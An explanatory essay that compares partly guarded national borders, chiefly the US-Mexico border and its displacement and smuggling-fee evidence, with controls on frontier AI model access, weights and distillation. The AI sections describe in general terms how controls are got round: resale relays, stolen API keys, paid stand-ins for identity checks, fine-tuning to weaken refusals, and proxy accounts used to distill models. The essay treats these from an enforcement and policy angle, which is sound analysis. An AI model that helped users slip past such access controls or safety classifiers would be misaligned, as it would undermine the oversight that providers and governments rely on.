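# Do leaky borders predict how controls on AI model weights and API access erode?

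## What is a de facto open border, and what is the equivalent for an AI model?

A de facto open border is closed in law, but most people who want to cross it can, because enforcement is missing or weak. The phrase comes from writing on migration. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have an equivalent. Companies and governments forbid certain people to use or hold the most capable models, but some of those people get them anyway through resellers, false accounts, stolen credentials or copies.

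It is an open question whether leaky borders and AI controls are similar enough for one to predict the other. Research on half-guarded borders supports at least five predictions, including displacement, in which traffic moves to a less guarded route when another route closes. The comparison is a hypothesis about enforcement and implies no view on migration, since people who disagree about whether a border should be open can still agree on how well it is guarded.

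### Open in law and open in practice

Some borders are open by law. The Schengen area is a group of European countries that have abolished routine border control among themselves. Its main rulebook is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Schengen Borders Code. Under the version in force since October 2025, people of any nationality may cross an internal border "at any point without a border check on persons", so a hiker who walks from France into Belgium through a wood is not evading a border check. Governments can temporarily bring back internal controls, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1717 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats this as a last resort.

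India's border with Bangladesh was open de facto before India fenced it. The Nepali Times commentary *Porous societies sealed frontiers* contrasts it with the border between Nepal and India, which is open by agreement. The Bangladeshi frontier had been closed since the rise of East Pakistan, the territory that became Bangladesh, but people kept crossing it. Geography explains much of this. *Border Fencing in India* (Saddiki, 2017) describes a line that runs for 4,096.7 kilometres over plains, rivers and jungle, with almost no natural barriers, and cuts through crowded villages and even some houses. A man on the Bangladeshi bank of one narrow river told The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, that before the fence his family routinely crossed to visit his sister-in-law, whose home he could point to on the far side.

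India decided in 1986 to fence its whole border with Bangladesh. Saddiki says the first phase, about 854 kilometres, began in 1989. Global Challenges' *Battle of Identities at the India-Bangladesh Border* (2018) says construction began in 1993 and traces the project to the Assam Accord of 1985, in which the Indian government accepted the demands of a movement against irregular migration. Repeated flooding wrecked much of the early fence, and the government had to order replacements. By December 2025 the fence covered 3,239.92 kilometres, or 79.08 per cent of the border, according to a ministry reply reported in Jago News' *India fences nearly 80% of border with Bangladesh*. In an earlier reply to India's lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (2025), the government classed about 175 kilometres of the remaining gap as impossible to fence.

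It is harder to say whether the border is still open in practice. Saddiki concludes that fencing has made crossing more difficult but cannot end it, since people cut the wire or use the stretches of river. Global Challenges describes migrants, traders and visiting relatives who still cross every day with help from residents on both sides. Official figures in The Arunachal Times (2025) show 1,104 detected attempts and 2,556 arrests in the first eleven months of 2025. But arrests count only the people guards caught, and the length of a fence shows only how much effort went into stopping them. Even for the decades before the fence, the case for calling the border open rests on descriptions and memories, because nobody counted how many people tried to cross and how many succeeded.

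In *Evaluating migration policy effectiveness*, Czaika and de Haas (2015) distinguish an implementation gap, the difference between a policy on paper and what officials carry out, from an efficacy gap, which concerns how far the policy, once carried out, changes migration. An unpatrolled riverbank is an example of the first, and a riverbank that people still cross at night despite regular patrols is an example of the second. Czaika and de Haas add that researchers measuring efficacy have to control for other causes of migration, such as economic growth and the demand for labour.

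That last condition matters because a border can be quiet without being well guarded. Saddiki sees no serious problem of border management between India and China, because few people or goods move between them and the Himalayas stand in the way of those that might. The lack of traffic is little evidence of how well the border is guarded, so a test of openness has to start with the people who want to cross.

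One test counts a border as de facto open if G/W is greater than one half. W is the number of people whom the rule excludes and who would cross if crossing were lawful. G is the number of them who get across, accepting the expense, delay, danger and risk of punishment. A person who hears the smuggler's price and stays at home counts in W but not in G, so the rule has stopped that person even though no guard did. The cut-off at one half is a convention that gives "most" a definite meaning, and a border with a ratio of 0.4 also leaks badly.

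### Why control needs three parts

The European Union's border code divides border control into checks and surveillance. Officers carry out checks at authorised crossing points to establish whether people, their vehicles and their belongings may enter or leave. People may cross an external border only at these points and during opening hours, and member states must set penalties for crossing elsewhere. Because checks work only on people who present themselves, guards must also watch the stretches between crossing points, and the crossing points themselves when they are shut. They must patrol or station themselves at sensitive places, and change their hours and methods suddenly and often so that nobody can plan around them.

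Border checks and patrols together still miss the large group of people who enter lawfully and then break the terms of entry. Most visitors from outside the area may stay for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. An airport officer cannot know which of them will leave on time, and a patrol on a mountain path will not meet them. The code therefore relies on an electronic Entry/Exit System that logs each arrival and departure. If a visitor's permitted stay ends with no recorded exit, the authorities may presume that the visitor has overstayed. The visitor can rebut this with evidence such as a transport ticket, and otherwise may be returned.

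The third part is checks inside the country. The code's definition of border control excludes them, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1896* (2019) includes them in border management, which it divides into four tiers: measures in countries of origin and transit, such as visa policy; measures with neighbouring countries; control at the external border; and measures within the Schengen area, including return. Under the 2024 amendment, police may verify a person's identity, nationality and right to stay in order to reduce illegal immigration, but only if they act on a risk assessment and do not check everyone systematically.

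A state that drops checkpoints, patrols or inland checks creates a predictable weakness. People can walk around the checkpoints if there are no patrols, and they can enter on a tourist visa and settle if there are no inland checks. A state that relied on inland checks alone would have to search its whole population for people it could have turned back at a checkpoint.

### Weights, APIs and copies

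The AI systems behind chatbots are large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it one fragment at a time. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that its developer sets by training it on vast amounts of text and then on examples of good and bad answers. The weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, because they are computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model without its developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

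Developers distribute their models in two main ways. With a closed model, such as those in Anthropic's Claude series, the developer keeps the weights and others can use the model only through a service. They can type into a website or app, or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Each API request includes a key, a secret string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model this way in January 2025.

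Two further techniques fall between using a model and possessing one. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model to a task or style by briefly training it on a narrower set of examples. Some providers of closed models sell this as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains and runs a private variant, so the weights never leave the provider's machines. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Someone sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains a second model to answer similarly. The second model has its own weights and some of the first model's ability. Developers openly distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a border problem when an outsider does it against the provider's terms.

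### The perimeter of a closed model

A single closed model has a perimeter that someone could map, with three kinds of authorised crossing point and at least six other ways through.

| Way through | What happens | What gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up (authorised) | A person opens an account and passes the provider's identity check, if there is one | Use |
| Enterprise contract (authorised) | A company signs a sales agreement covering its staff or its products | Use |
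| Cloud platform (authorised) | A licensed computing company offers the model to its own customers | Use |
| Resale | An account holder relays other people's requests for a fee | Use |
| Stolen keys | Someone sends requests on a paying customer's credential | Use |
| Contractors | An outside worker with access to internal systems shares it or misuses it | Use, and at worst weights |
| Copied outputs | Someone trains another model on the answers | Capability |
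| Theft of weights | An intruder or an insider copies the files | Weights |
| Open release | A developer publishes the weights of this model or of one that matches it | Weights or capability |

The three parts of border control have rough equivalents here. The passport desk corresponds to an identity check at sign-up, which may ask for anything from a phone number to a photo ID with a live selfie. Monitoring what customers do after they are admitted resembles the inland check. Both are meant to catch misuse that begins after entry, such as a customer who passes every sign-up test and starts reselling access the next day. Fine-tuning also belongs under this inland check, because a customer who was admitted lawfully may use it to make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, a little like a visitor who takes a job that the visa forbids.

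The border comparison fits least well when it comes to patrolling the gaps between crossings. A land border has empty country between its posts, but every request to a closed model reaches a service run by the provider or a licensed platform, even if it comes through a reseller (Chinese developers call one kind of relay a transfer station) or uses a stolen key. These users are like travelers who enter at an official crossing on someone else's papers. In principle, they should be easier to catch than a person crossing a forest at night, because the provider or platform handles all of the traffic and can look for an account that behaves like several hundred people. If they aren't caught, the failure lies in the access checks or the monitoring of use, even if the route looks from outside like a way around them. Only the theft of weights and open release let people use a model without going through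 such a service.

Open release also differs from the other entries because nobody crosses a border. If a rival company publishes a model as good as the closed one, the closed model's controls are still intact, but people can get equivalent capabilities elsewhere, either free or for a price.

### What "de facto open" would mean for each thing that leaks

The last column of the table separates use, capability and weights, which people often confuse when they say that a model has leaked. Use is getting answers from the model. Capability is the ability to do what the model does, with that model or another. The weights are the model's files. Someone who has the weights and the hardware to run them has all three. Someone who has only use depends on the provider, who can close the account at any time, but with enough stored answers that person may gain capability by distillation. A provider cannot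 take back capability or weights once someone else has them.

When the control is on use, the excluded group is the people and firms that the provider or a government bars, for example because of where they live or because of past abuse. A closed model is de facto open for use if most members of that group who want it get answers from it on terms they accept. Those terms may include a reseller's mark-up, an unreliable connection, or a stranger being able to read every request. The answers must come from the named model, so a buyer who pays for a frontier model and receives a cheaper one under its name has not gained access.

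Capability needs a different test, because the people excluded do not need this particular model. The tester first sets a level of ability, such as a score on a stated set of programming tasks, and then checks whether most of the people the controls should hold back can run some model that reaches it. The main obstacle for them is the wait. The capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it, might be three months or three years, and a student will accept a wait that an army or a competing company will not. Czaika and de Haas's warning about other causes applies strongly here, because rivals also improve through their own research. A short lag can therefore leave a capability open to everyone without being evidence of a leak. To attribute the short lag to a leak, one would have to estimate how long the rivals would have taken without it.

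For the weights of a closed model, the rule excludes almost everyone outside the developer and the partners that run the model for it. G/W stays near zero as long as no copy circulates, but it jumps close to one within days if someone posts a copy that anyone can download. A thief who keeps the files private barely changes the ratio, so the weights still count as closed under this test, even if the thief is a hostile government and the theft does more damage than a million unauthorised chatbot users. The test measures how widely a rule fails, so the harm from each failure has to be estimated separately.

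## What happens when a state guards only part of its border?

Most of what researchers know about partly guarded borders comes from the US-Mexico border, which is nearly 2,000 miles long. Before enforcement tightened in the 1990s, most people who crossed it unlawfully did so in a few cities. Gathmann (2004) says in *The Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* that they often just had to jump over a fence. About 45 per cent of arrests were in the San Diego sector and another 21 per cent in the El Paso sector. The Border Patrol, which polices the land between official crossings, set out to stop unlawful crossings in those two cities first.

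### From the cities to the desert

Until September 1993, Border Patrol agents in El Paso, Texas, let people cross the Rio Grande from the Mexican city of Ciudad Juárez fairly freely, then tried to catch them in the city. That month the Border Patrol launched Operation Hold the Line, which moved the agents up to the border along a 20-mile stretch where an estimated 8,000 people had been crossing each day. Arrests fell from 700 a day to about 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *El Paso Plan Deters Illegal Immigrants* (1994).

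A fall in arrests is hard to interpret when agents have also changed how they work, so researchers at the University of Texas also looked at school enrolment, births, petty crime and other signs in El Paso. They concluded that the operation had deterred many local crossers, such as street vendors, while people heading for jobs farther inside the country found other routes. The deterrence also weakened over time, and some people who used to cross every day began staying longer in El Paso.

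Operation Gatekeeper followed in San Diego in October 1994. It began with five miles of border that accounted for nearly a quarter of all illegal crossings in the country and later grew to cover all 66 miles of the sector, according to *INS' Southwest Border Strategy* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which then ran the Border Patrol, expected traffic to move. It planned to close the urban routes and push people either to official crossings or into remote country, where it expected agents to find them more easily and deserts and mountains to deter many.

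Arrests did move, as the INS data in the review show for US fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Border Patrol sector | Arrests in 1993 | Arrests in 1996 | Arrests in 2000 | Change, 1993–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, California | 531,689 | 483,815 | 151,681 | −71% |
| El Paso, Texas | 285,781 | 145,929 | 115,696 | −60% |
| El Centro, California | 30,058 | 66,873 | 238,126 | +692% |
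| Yuma, Arizona | 23,548 | 28,310 | 108,747 | +362% |
| Tucson, Arizona | 92,639 | 305,348 | 616,346 | +565% |
| Four other Texas sectors | 249,171 | 476,745 | 413,083 | +66% |
| Whole border | 1,212,886 | 1,507,020 | 1,643,679 | +36% |

Some of the increase in Arizona arrests must reflect extra staff, because the number of agents in the Tucson sector rose from 281 to 1,513. But San Diego's force doubled, and its arrests still fell by 71 per cent. The change in total crossings is much less clear, because arrest figures count people again each time they are caught and leave out everyone who gets through. GAO concluded that traffic had shifted but that nobody could say whether fewer people were getting in.

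Smugglers favoured small towns over empty desert because they needed roads on both sides of the border and houses where they could hide people. In Douglas, Arizona, which had about 14,000 residents, arrests rose eightfold between 1994 and 2000. Local officials said that the town went from two or three taxicabs to between 20 and 40 taxi companies almost overnight, and that smugglers used them to drive people to Phoenix. The Border Patrol had foreseen the shift to Douglas when it tightened control in nearby Nogales, but it did not have enough agents to reinforce both towns at once. It also added to the problem by driving people it had caught in Nogales to Douglas and sending them back to Mexico from there. Many then tried to cross again at Douglas.

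### Two routes in an invented example

Simple arithmetic shows how crossings can nearly stop on one stretch of border while the total number hardly changes. Suppose 1,000 people would like to cross, and the most they will pay ranges evenly from zero to $5,000. The price includes the smuggler's fee, the lost time and the danger, converted into dollars. If the cheapest route costs *c* dollars, everyone with a limit above *c* crosses, so the share who cross is (5,000 − *c*) / 5,000.

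At first the cheapest route runs through a city and costs $1,000, so 800 people cross there. The state then guards the city, which raises the cost of crossing there to $4,000. The 700 people who still want to cross take a desert route that costs $1,500. Traffic in the city has fallen by 100 per cent and total traffic by 12.5 per cent.

The guards have diverted 700 of the original 800 people to the desert route and deterred the other 100. *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea* calls these the diversion effect and the deterrence effect. Without the desert route, 200 people would have paid the $4,000 and total traffic would have fallen by 75 per cent. Once crossing at the city costs more than $1,500, extra guards there have no further effect, because people can cross the desert for $1,500. If all 1,000 would cross a lawful border for free, the ratio G/W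 has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.7, so the border is still de facto open.

The example assumes that everyone can use either route with equal ease. But a woman who sells sweets on the streets of El Paso would not trek through Arizona to get there, so she had only one route. This may be why Hold the Line deterred local crossers so much better than labour migrants.

If the whole cost of crossing is a smuggler's fee, smugglers' revenue in the example also rises from $800,000 to $1,050,000, even though they have 100 fewer customers.

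### What smugglers charged

Gathmann measured the effect on fees with the Mexican Migration Project, a survey of households in Mexican communities that covers past trips, including where people crossed and what they paid a smuggler, or *coyote*. Gathmann matched the histories of more than 2,000 unauthorised migrants to records of the hours agents spent watching each sector. The average fee rose 55 per cent, from $264 before 1986 to $410 afterwards, and most of the increase came after 1993.

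The patrols may not have caused all of that. A government may send agents to wherever crossings are surging, and a surge can raise fees by itself. To separate the two effects, Gathmann used changes in the federal drug-enforcement budget. That budget affects how many hours agents spend at the border, because the Border Patrol also pursues drug traffickers. It should not directly affect what migrants pay, since drug and migrant smuggling were mostly separate trades. In the published version, *Effects of enforcement on illegal markets (2008)*, tighter enforcement raised fees by only 17 per cent. The move to remote crossings added $140 to the cost of migrating, over twice the direct effect on fees.

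Gathmann's model suggests why the direct effect was small. If smugglers compete freely, the fee settles at

P = w + qF,

where w is what the smuggler could earn in a lawful job, q is the chance of being caught and F is the cost of the punishment. The 2004 paper calculated that the smugglers' risk of capture had changed by at most 3 to 5 per cent during the 1990s, so they had little extra risk to charge for. Most had been migrants themselves, and there was a large pool of experienced crossers who could join the trade if fees rose.

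Douglas Massey, Jorge Durand and Karen Pren followed the same survey up to 2010 and found a far larger increase. Massey summarized their 2016 study in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wrote that the average fee, adjusted for inflation, was about $550 for most of the 1980s, $1,900 in 2000 and $2,700 in 2010. The three researchers attribute the rise mainly to enforcement, which they measure by the Border Patrol's budget.

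The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gathmann's enforcement records stop in 1998, and the analysis excludes anything that raised fees along the whole border in any given year. Massey and colleagues include those border-wide changes, but even with their statistical controls, it is hard to separate the effect of a national budget that grew for decades from the effects of other things that grew alongside it. It seems safe to say that partial enforcement raised fees, but how much of the fivefold rise it caused is uncertain.

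It is also uncertain how far organised businesses replaced individuals. By Massey's figures, the share of migrants who paid a guide rose from around 70 per cent in the early 1970s to 100 per cent in 2010, so people did stop crossing alone. A desert walk of several days, with drivers and safe houses at the far end, also takes more organising than a jump over a city fence. GAO mentions smuggling rings that moved east to El Centro when the number of agents in San Diego rose. However, none of this measures how large the smuggling businesses were, and the market Gathmann describes consisted largely of former migrants earning extra money.

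### Deaths and longer stays

People also died in the desert. In the series Massey uses, deaths at the border fell from 147 in 1985 to 67 in 1993, just before the two operations took hold. They rose to 482 in 2005 and were still at 365 in 2010, when very few Mexicans were trying to cross. Massey and colleagues estimate that 5,119 fewer people would have died by 2010 if the Border Patrol's budget had stayed at its 1986 level. This estimate is rough at best, because it comes from comparing yearly deaths with the budget alone.

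Evidence on how and where people died supports the general claim. The Border Patrol recorded 1,013 deaths between October 1997 and June 2001, nearly 60 per cent of them from heat or drowning. INS officials told the auditors they had not expected so many people to attempt such harsh terrain. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* maps deaths in Arizona before and after Congress ordered more fencing in 2006. It finds that deaths rose substantially and formed larger clusters afterwards, with signs that people had moved to more dangerous routes.

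A guarded border can also keep people in. In the 1970s many Mexican men worked in the United States for a season and went home, knowing they could easily return. As each crossing became more expensive and dangerous, it made sense to cross once and stay. Massey and colleagues estimate that enforcement cut the chance of a first-time migrant going home within a year from about 45 per cent in the early 1980s to 17 per cent in 2010. They found no significant effect on whether men set out in the first place. Age and jobs mattered more to that decision. Mexican families had become smaller, and the men who had never migrated were getting older.

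This is how the undocumented population could grow from 3 million in 1986 to 12 million in 2008 while the government spent more and more on keeping people out. Princeton University's *Tighter enforcement along the U.S.-Mexico border backfired, researchers find* (2016) puts the cost from 1986 to 2010 at $35 billion. Even if the number of people arriving each year stays the same, the population grows when fewer leave. The survey is weaker on this point because it interviews most people in Mexico and so under-represents those who left for good.

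### How much does the total fall?

Gathmann estimated in 2004 that the deterrent effect was around 10 per cent, after enforcement had more than tripled. Later researchers could test this on a large building programme. Between 2007 and 2010 the United States built 548 more miles of barrier, about half of it to stop people on foot and the rest to stop vehicles, at a construction cost of $2.3 billion. Over roughly the same period, the number of recently arrived Mexican-born workers fell from 1.4 million in 2005 to 400,000 in 2015, but the timing alone does not show that the fence caused the fall.

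Allen, Dobbin and Morten (2019) estimate in *Border Walls* that the fence caused only about 5 per cent of that decline. They used Mexican government records of identity cards issued to 5.7 million Mexican citizens in the United States, most of them unauthorised. The records link a home municipality in Mexico to a destination county. The researchers divided the border into two-mile segments and calculated the cost of travelling from each Mexican municipality to each American labour market through each segment. A new fence affected some of these journeys much more than others, and comparing them let the researchers separate the fence's effect from that of a recession in a particular American city or a crisis in a particular Mexican town.

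A fence built to stop people on foot raised the cost of a route by 15 per cent. But migrants could go around it, so the average journey became only 3.9 per cent more expensive. Migrants were very willing to change route and fairly willing to change destination, but much less willing to stay in Mexico. Annual migration fell by about 46,000 people (standard error about 17,000). According to the model, a wall along the whole border would have reduced annual migration by only about 129,000.

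Feigenberg (2020), in *Fenced Out*, found much stronger deterrence from the same fence. Using Mexican survey data and the dates when construction reached each place, Feigenberg estimates that a fence in a border municipality cut migration by that municipality's residents by 27 per cent and by residents of neighbouring municipalities by 15 per cent. Migration from places away from the border fell by up to 35 per cent, depending on how many of their residents' usual crossing areas had been fenced. In *Building barriers* (2020), an American Economic Association podcast, Feigenberg said the size of the effect was a surprise. The fence still cost about as much per migrant deterred as hiring more agents would have, and it made each crossing more deadly by pushing people onto harsher terrain.

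Both studies find that fences deter some people and reroute others, which is evidence against the claim that fences do nothing, but they disagree about the proportions. Allen and colleagues argue that their comparison of individual journeys separates the fence's effect from other shocks better than Feigenberg's comparison of places. That seems fair, given how much the economy changed in those years, but their own estimate of the total effect depends on a model of how people choose between routes, destinations and staying at home.

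### Penalties and the fall after 2024

Besides rerouting, guards have to deal with people who try again. In Massey's figures, the chance of capture on a single attempt was 0.44 in 2009, the highest in four decades. Someone who faces that risk on each attempt and is willing to try up to four times has a 1 − 0.44⁴, or about 96 per cent, chance of getting in. This fits the survey, in which the chance of eventually getting in never fell below 95 per cent before 2009.

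Until 2005 the Border Patrol let more than 95 per cent of the Mexicans it caught return home without further penalty, so they risked little by trying again. In 2008 it began to impose sanctions instead. A formal removal order barred a person from applying for a visa for at least five years, and some people faced prosecution. Agents also took some men to a distant part of the border before releasing them into Mexico, which made it harder for them to rejoin a smuggler whose fee might have covered several attempts.

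Bazzi, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *Deterring Illegal Entry*, used fingerprint records from 973,171 arrests to see who was caught again. They compared men of the same age, birthplace and arrest history whom agents caught in the same place on the same day, but at different hours. A removal order took an agent 90 minutes to process, against 15 minutes for a voluntary return, so agents were less likely to impose the penalty during busy spells. Among men who received the penalty, the share caught again within 18 months was 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points lower, from a baseline of 24.2 per cent. The sanctions could account for 28 to 44 per cent of the fall in repeat arrests between 2008 and 2012.

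Repeat arrests are an imperfect measure of repeat attempts, since a man who has been punished might hide better the next time. Bazzi and colleagues checked this by looking only at men with one previous arrest, who they thought had less reason to take extra care, and the result barely changed. Earlier surveys of people caught by agents found no link between the sanctions and their plans to cross again. Even so, Bazzi and colleagues' result is some of the best evidence for real deterrence. A removal order is tied to a person's fingerprints, so it applies on every route.

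Suppose the state in the invented example leaves both routes unguarded, at $1,000 and $1,500, but adds such a penalty, which would-be crossers treat as an extra $2,000 cost on either route. The cheapest route now costs $3,000. Only 400 people cross, half as many as before, and nobody has moved to the desert.

A similar effect may help explain the steepest fall on record in arrests on the Mexican border. Agents made 1.53 million arrests there in fiscal 2024 (Center for Immigration Studies, *Breaking Down the FY 2024 Southwest Border Numbers*). The preliminary total for fiscal 2026 was 98,708 (EconoTimes, *Raul Ortiz Says Border Activity Has Eased as Apprehensions Hit 98,708*, 2026). In October 2026 there were 8,288, which the government says is 97 per cent below the peak of December 2023 (Newsroom America, *CBP October Encounters Lowest Ever to Start a Fiscal Year, DHS Says*, 2026). The border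 barrier still did not run the whole length of the border.

Much of the fall in unlawful border crossings came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, although his administration credits itself for it. The White House's *Trump border crackdown drives encounters to record October low* (2026) stresses that agents had released nobody they caught into the country for 18 months in a row. But the government's own percentage implies that arrests peaked at more than 230,000 in a month, and by September 2024 they had dropped by over three-quarters, to nearly 54,000. Between the peak and that September, President Biden had restricted asylum for people who crossed unlawfully, and Mexico had been stopping more migrants on their way north.

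Economic conditions may have contributed too, as they may have in early 2001, when arrests fell by 26 per cent. Officials and researchers gave GAO four possible explanations for that fall: the patrols were working, fewer Mexicans had gone home for Christmas and so fewer needed to come back, prospects in Mexico looked better, and jobs in the United States had become scarcer. Monthly arrest totals cannot separate causes like these, either for 2001 or for 2024 to 2026.

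Ending releases may still have had a large effect. Many people who reached the border in recent years wanted to claim asylum, so they had no reason to avoid the guards. In *Incentives Matter at the Border*, written for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, Richwine (2024) argues that people keep coming as long as they expect to gain more than they lose, and that policy works by changing the chance of success and the consequences of failure. If agents release nobody, the chance of success falls along the whole border at once, and an asylum seeker gains nothing by walking to a different stretch.

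### Visitors who stay

None of this affects people who arrive lawfully by plane and don't leave. About two-thirds of undocumented migrants from Mexico entered across the land border, according to figures that Bazzi and colleagues cite, so around a third came some other way. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025) records 538,548 overstays among 46.7 million expected departures in fiscal 2024 by visitors who had come by air or sea, a rate of 1.15 per cent. At the end of the year, 482,954 of the people who overstayed had no recorded departure.

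That last number overstates how many remained for good. It had fallen to 427,204 by early February 2025, as people left late or gained lawful status. The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP, 2025) notes that the fiscal 2023 overstay rate for students and exchange visitors dropped from 3.5 to 2.03 per cent over 15 months as the records caught up. But the report leaves out overstays by people who arrived by land, because the United States has no complete record of who drives or walks out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonimmigrant Overstays*, members of Congress have complained that immigration officers pursue only a fraction of the people who overstay.

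Almost every visitor obeys the rules, but several hundred thousand a year overstay. If overstays have continued at even half their 2024 level, they now far outnumber arrests at the land border, although an arrest is not equivalent to a successful stay. This does not show that guards in the desert led people to enter by air instead. A tourist visa requires proof of income and an interview, which rules out many of the people who would otherwise cross on foot. In a 2006 survey cited by Allen and colleagues, 15 per cent of low-skilled Mexicans who went to work in the United States had legal papers for entry, compared with 43 per cent of the high-skilled.

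### Five predictions

Evidence from the Mexican border supports five predictions about what happens when a state or company guards some entry routes and leaves others open. These predictions apply to controls on a particular place or channel. A penalty that applies to a person wherever they go, or a change that makes entry by any route less worthwhile, may reduce total entries without shifting people to other routes.

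1. Traffic is displaced. Routes that already have the roads and houses smugglers need should receive most of it. For an AI model, use through resellers or other platforms should grow soon after a provider closes a direct route. If the excluded users simply give up, the prediction fails.

2. Middlemen's fees rise. The Mexican evidence is firm on the direction and vague on the size. Where many people can become middlemen and few of them face punishment, the rise may be small. A reseller who charges less than the official price would count against the prediction, unless the discount comes from stolen access or from passing off a cheaper model as the real one.

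3. Organised middlemen replace individuals. This has the weakest support of the five, because the border data show that people stopped crossing alone but say little about the size of the businesses they hired. With AI models, one would expect fewer people borrowing a friend's account and more buying from services with many accounts, customer support and spare routes.

4. Many unauthorised entrants come through lawful gates. For AI models, these are the customers who resell access or copy outputs from genuine accounts. If nearly all unauthorised use came from break-ins and stolen files, the prediction would be wrong.

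5. Total traffic falls, but by less than at the guarded stretch. This needs two measurements, one of the channel that the provider closed and one of all the channels together. A fall in the first with no change in the second would mean pure displacement. If both fell by the same proportion, the control would have worked far better than the fences did.

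## What do the official controls on frontier models check?

Some controls on frontier models block one route to access, as the fences on the Mexican border blocked particular crossings. Refusing Chinese phone numbers, for example, blocks one way of signing up. Other controls, such as matching a face to a passport, check the person whichever route they use. Most of the evidence is about Anthropic. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes it as the strictest company about blocking users by location.

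### Country, phone and card

Anthropic sells access to Claude only in countries on a published list. Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were barred by September 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Anthropic's commercial terms make the list part of the contract, so a customer who connects from Moscow breaks that contract.

Qian says someone in China who wants to register needs a phone number that Anthropic accepts, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. These suggest where a customer lives, but they don't show who is typing. A request routed through a server in Singapore carries that server's internet address, whether the sender is in Singapore or Shanghai.

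The government on the other side of a border can also help guard it, as Mexico did when it stopped migrants on their way north. Anthropic gets little such help. China blocks many foreign websites, but Qian says its government is not especially keen to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models.

OpenAI has the same ban on customers in countries that the United States regards as adversaries. The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI did not require identity checks. However, OpenAI says on its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks for government ID and makes no exceptions. Both can be true if most customers are never asked. Google also limits its Gemini API to listed countries, which do not include mainland China.

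### Who owns the customer

A Chinese company can get around a list of countries by opening an office in Singapore and signing up there. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic therefore extended its ban to organisations under the control of an unsupported country, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

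Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also said that these companies could use Claude to build applications for the military, or train competing models on Claude's answers.

The 50 per cent line is only one example of control. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. The Beijing company has a 36 per cent financial share of the software firm (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. The software firm is under Chinese control, so the ban should cover it even though the Beijing company's share is less than half.

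To enforce this, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers, and a card payment does not reveal that. By August 2026 it had added a business check, which asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and for photo ID from the applicant. Anthropic can look up the number in a company register, but some registers do not list owners, and others show only the nearest holding company.

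### Passports and selfies

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian says this made Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity so closely. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user must have the physical document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a selfie with a phone. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs are not acceptable. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the pictures.

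Most users never go through this. Anthropic says the request may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, or as part of routine, safety and compliance checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* adds that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can also prompt it. In this respect the request resembles the risk-based police checks inside the Schengen area.

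The check can show that a real person with a real document sat in front of a camera, but not who will use the account afterwards. Qian describes brokers who pay people in poorer countries to pass such checks for somebody else.

### Release to selected partners

Anthropic's strictest control is choosing who gets a model. In April 2026 it said that only a small group of partners would get Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 for partners doing defensive security work and Fable 5 for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Anthropic kept this division for the next versions in September, limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences,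 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

A short list of partners is easy to check, but Anthropic can't tell from it which of a partner's thousands of employees and contractors are using the model, or why.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the main barrier between the public and its dangerous abilities is a check on requests. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange, block requests that seem to seek help with an attack. They work like customs officers, who search a suitcase no matter who is carrying it. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the blocking threshold still won't reach anything dangerous. It also says that making any model fully resistant to such tricks is probably impossible.

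### From model weights to model use

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US attempt to control AI models through export law. The rule limited exports of AI chips and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models. A check like this applies when a company sends the weights abroad, but not when someone abroad uses the model without receiving them.

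The licence requirement never took effect. In May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it, but in either case no company needs a licence under it.

Officials then turned their attention from weights to what people could learn by using a model. In a memo on distillation published on 23 April 2026, the White House warned that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Qian thinks this misreads the market, because most people who use such accounts are developers, students and hobbyists who want a better model. If so, the White House was right to worry about distillation but described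 only a small part of the traffic.

### The order of 12 June 2026

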